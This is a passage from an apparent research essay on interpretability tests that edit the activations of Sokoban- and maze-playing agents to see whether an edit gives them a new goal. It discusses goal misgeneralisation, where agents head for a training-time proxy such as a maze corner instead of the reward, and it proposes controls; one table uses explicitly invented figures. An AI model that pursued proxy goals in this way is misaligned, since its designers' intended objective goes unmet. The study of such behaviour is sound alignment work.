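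If reaching the squares on the circle had been the agent's goal, extra thinking time would have given it no reason to avoid them. But thinking steps add both computation and elapsed time. The network has a memory, so it could have learned to walk about for the first few steps of any episode, whatever the board looks like, and thinking steps would use up that period too.

The researchers also paired the start of each cycle in hard levels with the same time step in an episode where the agent wasn't cycling. The box-direction probe had an F1 score of 51.1 at the start of cycles and 68.1 at the matched steps. The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, which a fixed clock wouldn't explain. The plan also improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 points of F1 per step compared with 0.60, but this is weaker evidence against a clock because a worse plan has more room to improve.

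The same paper reports a version of the experiment with newly trained agents that could also stand still. The penalty for a move was always 0.1, and the researchers set the penalty for standing still between 0.05 and 0.1. The lower the penalty for standing still, the more the agents did it, while the total number of steps spent cycling or standing still stayed roughly constant. The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60% across these agents, so their skill differed, but we would expect them to replace cycling with standing still if the purpose of both was to wait.

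Some cycles remain even after six thinking steps. The researchers think a small fraction are accidents. A probe they trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. They conclude that the network probably has no representation of being in a cycle.

Researchers can apply the same method to edited agents by working out what a behaviour might give the agent, supplying that by other means, and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. If an edited agent walks to a corner at the start of a level, giving it a few thinking steps may be enough to stop this. This check should be routine, because an edit that disturbs the plan could easily make the agent pace more. Widening a passage, described earlier, applies the method to a box that the agent may only have pushed out of the way. If the behaviour disappears, that is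 good evidence that it was only a means, but persistence is weaker evidence that it has become an end, because the test rules out only the benefit that the researcher thought to supply.

A box on an empty square might also be there because the network's activations mark that square as a target.

### Where to write in a false target

The simplest thing to change is the picture of the board. The agent of Taufeeque and colleagues receives one pixel per square, coloured by the kind of square, so a researcher can recolour one floor pixel as a target without changing the game's own record. The agent then sees five targets for four boxes, which it never saw in training. To keep the numbers equal, the researcher can also paint over a real target.

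The painted target leaves the network itself unchanged, so any odd behaviour comes from false information. This makes it a useful comparison for edits made inside the network.

The next place to test is the encoder, whose filters start the backward part of a plan by raising activity in path channels beside each target. The encoder has no nonlinear steps, so in 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues could combine its filters with the ones that follow into single 9×9 filters running straight from the image to the path channels. A target pixel therefore adds a fixed pattern of activity around itself, except for effects at the board's edges. A researcher can compute this pattern and add it around an empty square.

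Adding the whole pattern to the encoder's output would have exactly the same effect as painting the pixel, because the picture reaches the network only through the encoder. The edit becomes interesting when the researcher adds only the part that enters the box-movement channels. The network would then have the beginning of a path to the square, without the other signals that normally go with a target.

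Changing the encoder's weights is less precise because the same filter runs at every square, so a weight edit can't single out one square by its position. It can only change how the network responds to something visible there, wherever that thing appears on the board.

The third place is the group of eight channels that Taufeeque and colleagues call entity channels and that respond mainly to targets. The researchers' notes describe one channel as active on targets and negative on boxes and the agent, another as active on the squares above and below a target, and another as active when the agent stands below a box that is already placed. A regression on the current board and the agent's later moves reproduces the individual channels with correlations from 39.2% to 99.0%. For the group as a whole, the correlation is 76.7%, and the current board alone gives 70.7%, so these channels mostly describe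 what is on the board now.

Raising the target channels at an empty square may not attract any boxes. In the example that Taufeeque and colleagues analyse, target channels in the first layer send a negative signal that stops a path from continuing past the target, while the encoder starts the backward path. Editing only the target channels could therefore create a square where paths stop but none begin, while editing only the path channels could create a path that leads to the square and continues past it. To make the agent treat the square as a target, the researcher would probably need both edits, and would have to renew them at every tick because the encoder keeps feeding in the actual board.

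Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper reports writing a false target into the network, so these tests are proposals. Retargeting means giving a planner a new goal while leaving its planning intact. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed it in general form in 2022 under the slogan "retarget the search". He argued that if a trained network contains a general search process that takes a goal as its input, one could find that input and write in a goal of one's choice. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post about an agent that plays the Minecraft-like game Craftax, mentions the Sokoban work in passing and describes retargeting as infeasible in Craftax.

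Sokoban doesn't offer an obvious input of this kind. The network searches for paths to whatever squares the board marks as targets, and every level it trained on had the same objective, so it didn't need to store the objective separately. A researcher can probably redirect its search to another square. Replacing "put boxes on targets" with an unrelated goal would be much harder, because nobody knows of a place in the network that stores the original one.

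### Redirecting an agent in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues redirected a simpler agent in this way. The agent walks through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

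The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the channels' activity and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels represent the cheese's position, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. It changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little other information.

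The researchers then set just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, in one of these channels, to +5.5. In several mazes the agent walked to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the value by hand on one maze. The method worked only partly, and it was harder to steer the agent towards places far from the route to the top-right corner.

To test how well editing the network's channels could redirect the agent, researchers removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to walk directly to each square when the edit targeted it. They averaged over the steps so that long paths didn't automatically score lower. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

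The result is mixed evidence of a new end. The agent gave up a reward of 10 in the mazes where it walked past the cheese, and the same kind of edit worked in mazes with different layouts. But these mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. Researchers therefore can't test half of the criterion for a new end, which is whether the agent takes another route when its usual one is blocked. Sokoban levels usually have several routes, so a false target in Sokoban would allow a stricter test.

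A later project extended the maze work to Heist, a game where the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes a network in which the three keys shared the same channels, which were active at different strengths for each key. In a maze without locks, where the agent could take any object first, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time.

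The author's explanation is that activations in the network normally rise as the agent collects keys, so raising them all produces a state like the one after the blue key is gone. The agent may therefore have gone for the green key because its activations matched a later stage of the game. If so, it was still following its usual order, but starting from the wrong point in it. The author also warns that an edit can work reliably without using the mechanism the network normally uses to choose.

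### False information or a new end

The same doubt applies to the maze result. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the original blog post on the experiments, said that the researchers had changed the network's "runtime goals". But a channel that is active where the cheese is might only record that position. Writing in a false position would then mislead an agent whose goal is still the cheese.

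Two results favour this simpler reading. When Mini and colleagues transferred activations from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to where the cheese had been in that maze. When the cheese had been far from the corner, the agent ignored its location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The agent treated the false cheese like real cheese, so its preferences seem to have survived the edit.

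The researchers also subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. This made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, and they report that it was often equivalent to the network not perceiving cheese at that location. Adding the same difference didn't make the agent more likely to head for the cheese. If the difference had encoded how much the agent wanted cheese, one might have expected adding it to have the opposite effect from subtracting it.

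The same objection applies to a false target in Sokoban, since an agent that parks a box there may only be mistaken about where the targets are. The game draws a box on a target in a different colour from a box anywhere else, so when the box reaches the false target, an accurate image shows it as unplaced, with a real target still empty. Given this information, an agent that was only mistaken should push the box on to the real target, while an agent whose end is to have a box on the false target should leave it there.

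The proposed test would have three parts.

1. Show the *unedited* agent a painted target in place of a real one. When a box arrives, restore the true picture, and record whether the agent takes the box to the real target. This shows how a misinformed agent with its ordinary objective reacts to a correction.
2. Make the internal edit, leave the picture true throughout, and see what the agent does once a box is on the square.
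3. Repeat the internal edit, but recolour the box on arrival so that it appears to be on a target.

Suppose the unedited agent corrects itself in nearly every level. If the edited agent also moves the box on when the picture is true, but leaves it when the picture is false, the edit has changed the agent's information about the board. If the edited agent leaves the box in both cases, it is more likely that the square has become an end. If even the unedited agent fails to correct itself, the test can't separate these explanations, because the agent may just be bad at recovering from a box in an unexpected place.

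Even if the agent leaves the box alone when shown an accurate image of the board, it may still be misinformed, because the edit has to keep running and may override the image at every tick. One of the eight entity channels could help test this. It is active on unsolved boxes and targets, and the regression reproduces it with a correlation of 95.6%. A researcher could leave this channel unedited and read it at the box's square. If it stays active while the agent leaves the box alone, the network still represents the box as unplaced, and misinformation is a less plausible explanation. If it becomes inactive, the false target has probably corrupted the network's representation of the board.

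The value head may not be a reliable way to find out whether the agent expects the finishing bonus. If it works by counting active squares in the path channels, as Taufeeque and colleagues suspect, it could give a high estimate after the last box reaches the false target just because no path is left to follow.

The distinction may also be less sharp in this network than in people. Someone who goes to the wrong shop for bread has a false belief about the shop and a desire for bread, and we can tell them apart because each also affects other things the person does. The belief might lead them to give a friend the same wrong directions, and the desire might lead them to buy bread somewhere else once they learn of the mistake. In the DRC, the known effects of marking a square as a target are that paths start and stop there, which we would also expect if the square were the agent's goal. The preference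 for targets over other squares seems to lie in the weights that connect the target signals to the path channels, and nobody has found a separate representation of it.

For some edits, there may be no further fact about whether the agent's information or its end has changed. The display test is still useful because it distinguishes edits whose effects disappear when the agent has a true picture of the level from those whose effects persist. If an edit must mark one particular square again at every tick, "false information" seems the better description unless the agent keeps the box there after a correction. A weight edit would be much closer to a new end if it made the agent park boxes beside a certain pattern of walls in level after level, with a true picture and no further help.

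### Features that accompanied targets in training

An unrewarded square can also become an end without any edit, through goal misgeneralisation, if it coincided with the reward in training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022, for example in an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes walks past it towards that corner, where there is no longer any reward.

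Mini and colleagues studied when the agent goes to the cheese rather than the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the two, which are conflict levels in the sense used here. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted whether it would, with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the path distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. They take this as a sign that the agent pursues the cheese because it sees it nearby, and they describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context.

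The agent might instead detect distant cheese only weakly, so some of its trips to the corner would come from poor information. Either way, testing on a single level could have given a misleading answer. A test of an unrewarded square in Sokoban should vary the box's distance from that square and from the nearest real target.

In Sokoban training, a box changed colour every time the agent earned a point for placing it, so an agent that was after the colour would have behaved exactly like one that was after boxes on targets. A researcher could separate the two by letting the agent push a box onto a real target without the box changing colour. If the agent then pushes the box off and tries elsewhere, it is relying on the colour, although it may be using the colour only as a sign that the box is placed.

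Goal misgeneralisation could also supply an agent that is likely to treat unrewarded squares as an end, which all the tests in this section lack. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks with the cheese confined to a corner region that ranged from a single square to 15×15. A researcher could similarly train several DRC agents on Sokoban levels whose targets always lie in one corner region, then give them levels with targets elsewhere. If some agents put boxes in the old region while real targets are empty, the researcher can check whether they still do so after thinking steps and under a true picture. If the tests miss an end that training has produced, a negative result for an edited agent would be very weak evidence that it has no such end.

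## Obstacles, withdrawal of the edit and checks for damage

A conflict level can be misleading if the edit has harmed the network. An edited agent that leaves a box on an empty square may have a new goal, but it may also be unable to plan the last few pushes, or the researcher may be keeping the box there by rewriting the network at every move. Five checks help tell these cases apart, whatever the candidate goal is. The researcher blocks the edited route, stops the edit, tests the edit in new levels, gives the agent more time to compute, and measures how much the edit damages the network.

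Running the checks in this order saves work. If the outcome disappears when its usual route is blocked, the evidence supports only a changed plan, and the researcher can stop. The damage controls come last because they must cover every level used in the other checks.

### Closing the edited route

Suppose an edit makes the agent swap the boxes in the two-box level drawn at the beginning. The agent pushes the upper box right onto the upper target, then down to the lower target. One wall square between the two targets blocks that route, as in the level on the left.

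```
Route closed      Sham wall

########          ########
#      #          #      #
# $  . #          # $  . #
#  @ # #          #  @  ##
# $  . #          # $  . #
#      #          #      #
########          ########
```

The upper box can still reach the lower target in five pushes: two right, two down and one right. The full swap still takes 22 moves and the direct solution 14, so the wall closes one route without making either assignment longer. If the edit changed only the route, the agent should go back to the direct solution. If putting the upper box on the lower target has become a goal, the agent should bring the box down one column earlier.

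The level on the right is a control. Its extra wall leaves the edited route open and both move counts unchanged. The control is necessary because small changes to an obstacle sometimes switch the unedited agent's plan for no visible reason. If the agent abandons the swap in both levels, the closed route doesn't explain the change.

The researcher also has to keep the edit from interfering with the new wall. Writing "down" on the upper target's square at every tick would keep restoring the closed route, and the network might plan straight through the wall. One solution is to write the edit once, before the first move, and add the wall afterwards. The sham-wall run then also shows whether the edit would have lasted without the obstacle.

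Bush and colleagues tested the effect of walls appearing in a level only on their unedited agent. In one of their five levels, the agent planned to push the central box straight down to a target. A wall then appeared in the way, and within a few steps the plan changed to pushing the box left, down and right to the same target. In another level, the new path went right, down, left and up. The pictures show plans read from one layer at a time over the first six steps, and don't include success rates. As a rough baseline, the unedited agent finds another route within about five steps. If an edited agent can't find another route even to its default targets, the edit has probably damaged its planning.

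When the same researchers removed walls instead, the agent switched to the new shorter route in three of five levels. In those three, the wall vanished after the first or second step. In the other two, it vanished after the second and third steps, so the pictures show only four and three further steps, and the plan may have changed later. Removing a wall is also a weaker check than adding one, because the agent can still follow its old plan. A new wall makes that plan impossible, so we can see what the agent does instead.

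### Stopping the edit

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent usually went back to a better plan once they stopped enforcing a worse one, though they don't say how many cases they tried. This doesn't show that the edit left the agent's goal unchanged, because a goal that existed only in the edited activations would also vanish when the edit stopped. Similarly, if a drug changes someone's appetite for a few hours, the person really does want different food during that time, even though the old appetite comes back.

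Because of how it works, the network is likely to revert after almost any edit to its activations. The encoder keeps feeding in the true board, and each new picture of the board cancels the activity for the move just made, as Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025. A path that the researcher writes into the activations therefore disappears as the agent follows it. Once the researcher stops writing, the network continues to plan from the true board with its original weights.

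Reversion therefore shows that the weights still produce the default behaviour without the edit and that the new behaviour depended on continued intervention. This is enough to reject the claim that the edit permanently changed the agent's goal, but not to determine whether the agent had a different goal while the edit was active.

The agent may also have returned to its old plan because the 2024 edits changed only one square at a time and left the rest of that plan in place. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit on narrow edits in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model tested in a grid world. The researchers transferred activations from runs in which the goal or the agent was in a different place, then checked whether the model's next action changed. Probes could read the relevant information, but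 editing a single layer didn't steer the model easily, which fits the idea that the information is spread over several layers. A fairer withdrawal test for the DRC, proposed here, would write a complete path in all three layers, erase the old one, and only then stop editing.

An edit that persists is equally hard to interpret. In the 13-square case described earlier, the network kept to the longer path after a single edit before the first move, but that path was only a different route to the same target. The DRC can keep a written path because its memory carries over from move to move. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no such memory, so an edit to its activations could not last beyond the current move. How long an edit lasts therefore depends partly on the architecture.

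Weight edits last until someone reverses them, but that doesn't mean they change the agent's goal either. Multiplying the hidden-state weights by 1.2, as described earlier, affects every level the network plays, yet it only helps the network extend longer plans. Restoring the original weights brings back the original agent whatever the edit did, so withdrawing the edit doesn't show whether the goal had changed. It is more useful to check whether the same outcome appears in new levels.

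### New levels and starting positions

An edit that gives the agent a new goal should produce the same kind of outcome in levels that the researcher had not seen when designing the edit. Bush and colleagues' detour study covers 200 levels but doesn't test this, because the researchers specified for each layout which squares made up the short route and which direction led onto the long one. The high success rates show that their method works in many levels when researchers supply this information for each one.

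Testing transfer requires a rule, fixed beforehand, that determines where to make the edit in any level without using the solution. An example is "strengthen 'down' on the square of the uppermost box". "Mark the squares on the way to the lower target" would not qualify, because someone would have to find the route first. If a fixed rule brings the uppermost box to the lowest target past many different arrangements of walls, the network must be working out the routes itself.

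The researcher also has to set the strength of the edit. Choosing it by trial, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in 2024, is reasonable for finding out whether an edit can work at all. But to support a claim about transfer, the researcher should choose the strength on one set of levels and report the results on another.

The smallest change is to move only the agent. The distance from each box to each target stays the same, but the walking distances change, so the researcher has to recalculate the shortest solution for each assignment. The researcher again needs unedited runs from the same starting positions.

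A weight edit needs no rule about where to write, because the network uses the same weights in every level, so it allows the cleanest transfer test. If an edited network leaves boxes beside a certain pattern of walls in hundreds of new levels, the researcher can't have supplied the routes. Neither group reports a weight edit of this kind.

An edit can fail to transfer simply because the new levels are too hard or because the rule picks out a box that cannot reach the outcome. The researcher should keep only levels where the unedited agent succeeds and a solver confirms that the candidate outcome is possible.

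### More time to think

Bush and colleagues built levels that show how extra computation affects a poor plan. A box and a target are at the far end of a corridor. Another target is on the corridor's entrance square, with a second box next to it and the agent next to that box. Pushing the second box straight onto its target takes one move and permanently blocks the corridor. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with two-square corridors, but needed three to do so with 14-square corridors.

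The researchers also looked at the agent's plan during the thinking steps. In their examples with the longest corridor, the arrows first led the agent straight into the nearby box. The path it planned to walk then grew backward from the far end of the corridor. When this path reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the nearby box out of the way.

This suggests another check, which neither group has run on an edited agent. If an edit has only disturbed the agent's route, thinking steps should give the network time to repair it, and the agent should return to its default behaviour. If the edit has given the agent a new goal, the extra time should help it reach the new outcome with fewer wasted moves and mistakes.

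How often the agent reaches the outcome is not enough to tell a changed goal from a changed plan. If the researcher keeps renewing the edit during the thinking steps, the written path has more time to spread and suppress competing paths, so even a forced route may become firmer. If the researcher makes the edit once and then waits, the thinking steps also test what happens after the edit is withdrawn, and a goal held in the activations may fade.

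A corridor level can provide a better measure if the quickest attempt at the *edited* outcome makes that outcome impossible. Suppose the edit is meant to bring a particular box to a particular target, but pushing the box there directly would trap it on the way. The agent may trap the box if it has no thinking steps. With several thinking steps, an agent pursuing the outcome should find the longer way round, but if the edit only forces the first push, the agent has no reason to look for that route.

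The unedited agent has to receive the same number of thinking steps, since the steps change its behaviour too. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent's success on medium levels drops slightly with more than 16 steps, so a range from zero to about eight would be sensible.

An edit can also have the same effect as extra thinking steps. In a similar set of 200 corridor levels, Bush and colleagues' agent solved none without extra thinking steps and the vast majority with them. The researchers then wrote part of the missing plan into the agent, either its step into the corridor or the push that moves the nearby box aside, and the agent could solve levels without the extra steps. An edited agent that needs fewer thinking steps may therefore have received part of its plan from the researcher, which is not evidence of a new goal.

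### Measuring damage

The most basic control is a random edit of the same size, like the random vectors in the detour study. But edits of the same size can disturb the agent by different amounts. In the wiping experiments described at the beginning, disturbing path channels did about four times as much harm as disturbing the same number of other channels. A random edit spread over all the channels could therefore look harmless just because much of it misses the plan. A fairer control would affect the same channels and squares for the same number of ticks, for example by writing a direction unrelated to the candidate end.

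The random control edit also has to be in the same layer as the edit it is compared with, because an edit's success depends on the layer. In the corridor levels, writing the agent's step into the corridor was highly successful in the second layer, while the box edit there did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box edit was the more successful one.

Varying the strength of the edit is another way to detect damage. Bush and colleagues found that edits failed when they were too weak or too strong, and they attribute the failures at high strength to activations unlike any the network normally produces. Editing extra squares on the long route helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones. Evidence for a claim should come from a range of strengths where the outcome is common and general performance is nearly normal. If the outcome appears only at strengths where the agent also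 starts to move at random, damage is the simpler explanation.

To measure general performance, the researcher needs levels where the edit should not matter. If the candidate end is a certain assignment, these are levels where the unedited agent already uses that assignment. A new end would give the agent no reason to fail there, so a lower success rate points to damage. Medium levels are probably more useful than unfiltered ones because they require more planning, and an edit might weaken planning without lowering the success rate much on easy levels.

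Deadlocks need a separate count. An agent that leaves a box on an unrewarded square may run out of time in a level it could still solve, while an agent with damaged planning will probably push boxes into corners all over the board. For small levels, a program can check whether a solution remains by searching every reachable position. The best-case score described earlier can't replace this count, because it records a success when one edit succeeds, even if the other two caused deadlocks.

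Locked levels can also distort move counts. In their study of pacing, Taufeeque and colleagues excluded circles the agent made after placing its last box, because circling in locked levels would have made the result depend on the time limit. Edited agents present the same problem, so average solution length should cover only solved levels, with deadlocks and timeouts reported alongside.

### How many levels are enough

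If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent levels, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At 80% success, 200 independent levels give a margin of error of ±5.5 percentage points. But the detour levels of Bush and colleagues come from 25 base levels, each in eight orientations. If the agent always does the same thing in all eight, there are only 25 independent observations, and the margin is about ±16 points.

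The true figure is probably somewhere between these. The network doesn't treat all directions equally, so a rotated level does add some information. If ρ is the correlation between results in different orientations of the same level, the effective number of levels is

200 / (1 + 7ρ).

With ρ at 0.5, this gives 44 levels and a margin of about ±12 points. Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by resampling the base levels, keeping all eight versions of each together, and measuring how much the success rate varies.

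In the detour study, Bush and colleagues report 80.6% success for box detours in the third layer, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across five trained probes. All five probes ran on the same levels, so the deviation measures variation between probes and doesn't tell us how the edit would do on other layouts. The main result is safe anyway, because random vectors hardly ever succeeded. The problem matters much more for a check for damage, which may have to detect a loss of five points.

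Repeated runs raise the same issue. Li and colleagues tested language models on 300 Sokoban positions, sampling eight responses to each position under each condition. The extra responses reduce the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but they don't add positions.

Detecting rare failures also takes many levels. If an edit causes no deadlocks in 200 independent levels, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, and with only 25 levels it could be about 11%. The medium validation set has 50,000 levels, and testing on 2,000 of them would measure the unedited agent's 76.6% success rate to within about 1.9 points. Running the edited and unedited agents on the same levels usually makes the comparison more precise.

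### What each explanation predicts

The table lists predictions for an edit to the activations. They are partly conjecture, because nobody has run all five checks on an edited Sokoban agent.

| Explanation | Usual route closed | Edit stopped | New levels and starts, same rule | More thinking steps | Damage controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed route | Default outcome by another route | Default route usually returns | Works only where the written route happens to fit | Default route tends to return | Nearly normal success |
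| Assignment as end | Same box on same target by another route | Default assignment usually returns | Same kind of pair past different walls | Same pair in fewer moves | Normal where the default has that pair |
| Order as end | Same order with different pushes | Default order usually returns | Same order in different layouts | Same order in fewer moves | Normal where that order is already best |
| Unrewarded square as end | Box reaches the square another way | Box usually moves on to a target | Boxes left on squares of the same kind | Box reaches the square in fewer moves | Normal where the level has no such square |
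| False information about the board | Box reaches the false target another way | Box usually moves on to a real target | Boxes go wherever the edit marks a target | Box reaches the false target in fewer moves | Normal where the false information is irrelevant |
| Damage | Mixed outcomes and more failures | Skill returns, except in levels already locked | Failures with no common outcome | Some failures disappear | Random edits do similar harm, with deadlocks in many places |

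The entries in the column for stopping the edit are nearly the same in every row, so withdrawing the edit can't establish or rule out a temporary goal. The rows for an unrewarded square and for false information are also almost identical, and telling them apart requires the recoloured-box test described in the previous section.

Results in practice are likely to be mixed. Suppose a researcher claims that an edit has made "the upper box on the lower target" an end. The first five rows below use two-box levels with various walls, where this pairing takes a few more moves than the default. Each row covers 200 levels, and all the numbers are invented.

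| Invented result | Edited | Random edit | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair reached, sham wall | 82% | 9% | 6% |
| Pair reached, usual route closed | 58% | 10% | 7% |
| Pair reached, edit stopped after the first push | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Pair reached, new levels | 47% | 9% | 8% |
| Pair reached, route closed, six thinking steps | 66% | 8% | 5% |
| Solved, default already has the pair | 88% | 91% | 96% |
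| Deadlocked, default already has the pair | 7% | 5% | 2% |

A changed route alone can't explain the second row. With its usual route closed, the edited agent still reaches the pair in 58% of levels, compared with 7% for the unedited agent. With the sham wall, which leaves the route open, the edit works in 82% of levels, so closing the route does lower the success rate. Perhaps the agent can't always find the other route, or perhaps the edit changed only the route in some levels and the assignment in others. Looking at the individual levels might show which.

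Because the figure is low after the edit stops, the researcher can claim that the agent has a new goal only while the edit is active. The result is lower in new levels than in the original ones but still far above both controls. The rule may work only for some layouts, or the chosen strength may suit the original levels better.

The rise from 58% to 66% with thinking steps is in the direction we would expect if the agent's goal had changed. But if we treat the two runs as separate samples of 200 independent levels, the margin of error on the difference is about ±9 points, so the rise may be due to chance. The number of wasted moves would be a better measure.

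The edit also lowers success by eight points (±5 or so) in levels where it should make no difference. Random edits lower it by five points, so most of the loss may come from any disturbance of this size. Damage doesn't explain why the edited agent so often brings one particular box to one particular target, since random edits rarely have that effect.

The researcher could reasonably report that, while the edit is active, it makes the agent reach the chosen pair by more than one route in over half of the levels. If the agent also fills the upper target with the other box, it is unlikely to be mistaken about where the targets are. The agent's extra moves slightly reduce its reward, but the researcher would still need the control from the section on assignments, which has an equally long default plan, to show that the agent makes them in order to reach the pair.

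If the 200 levels were 25 layouts in eight orientations each, the margin on the 58% could be as wide as ±19 points, which would still leave it well above the unedited agent's 7%. The margin on the eight-point drop in success rate could grow to about ±15 points. The researcher could still report that the agent reaches the pair by another route, but couldn't tell whether the edit had made the agent worse at solving levels.
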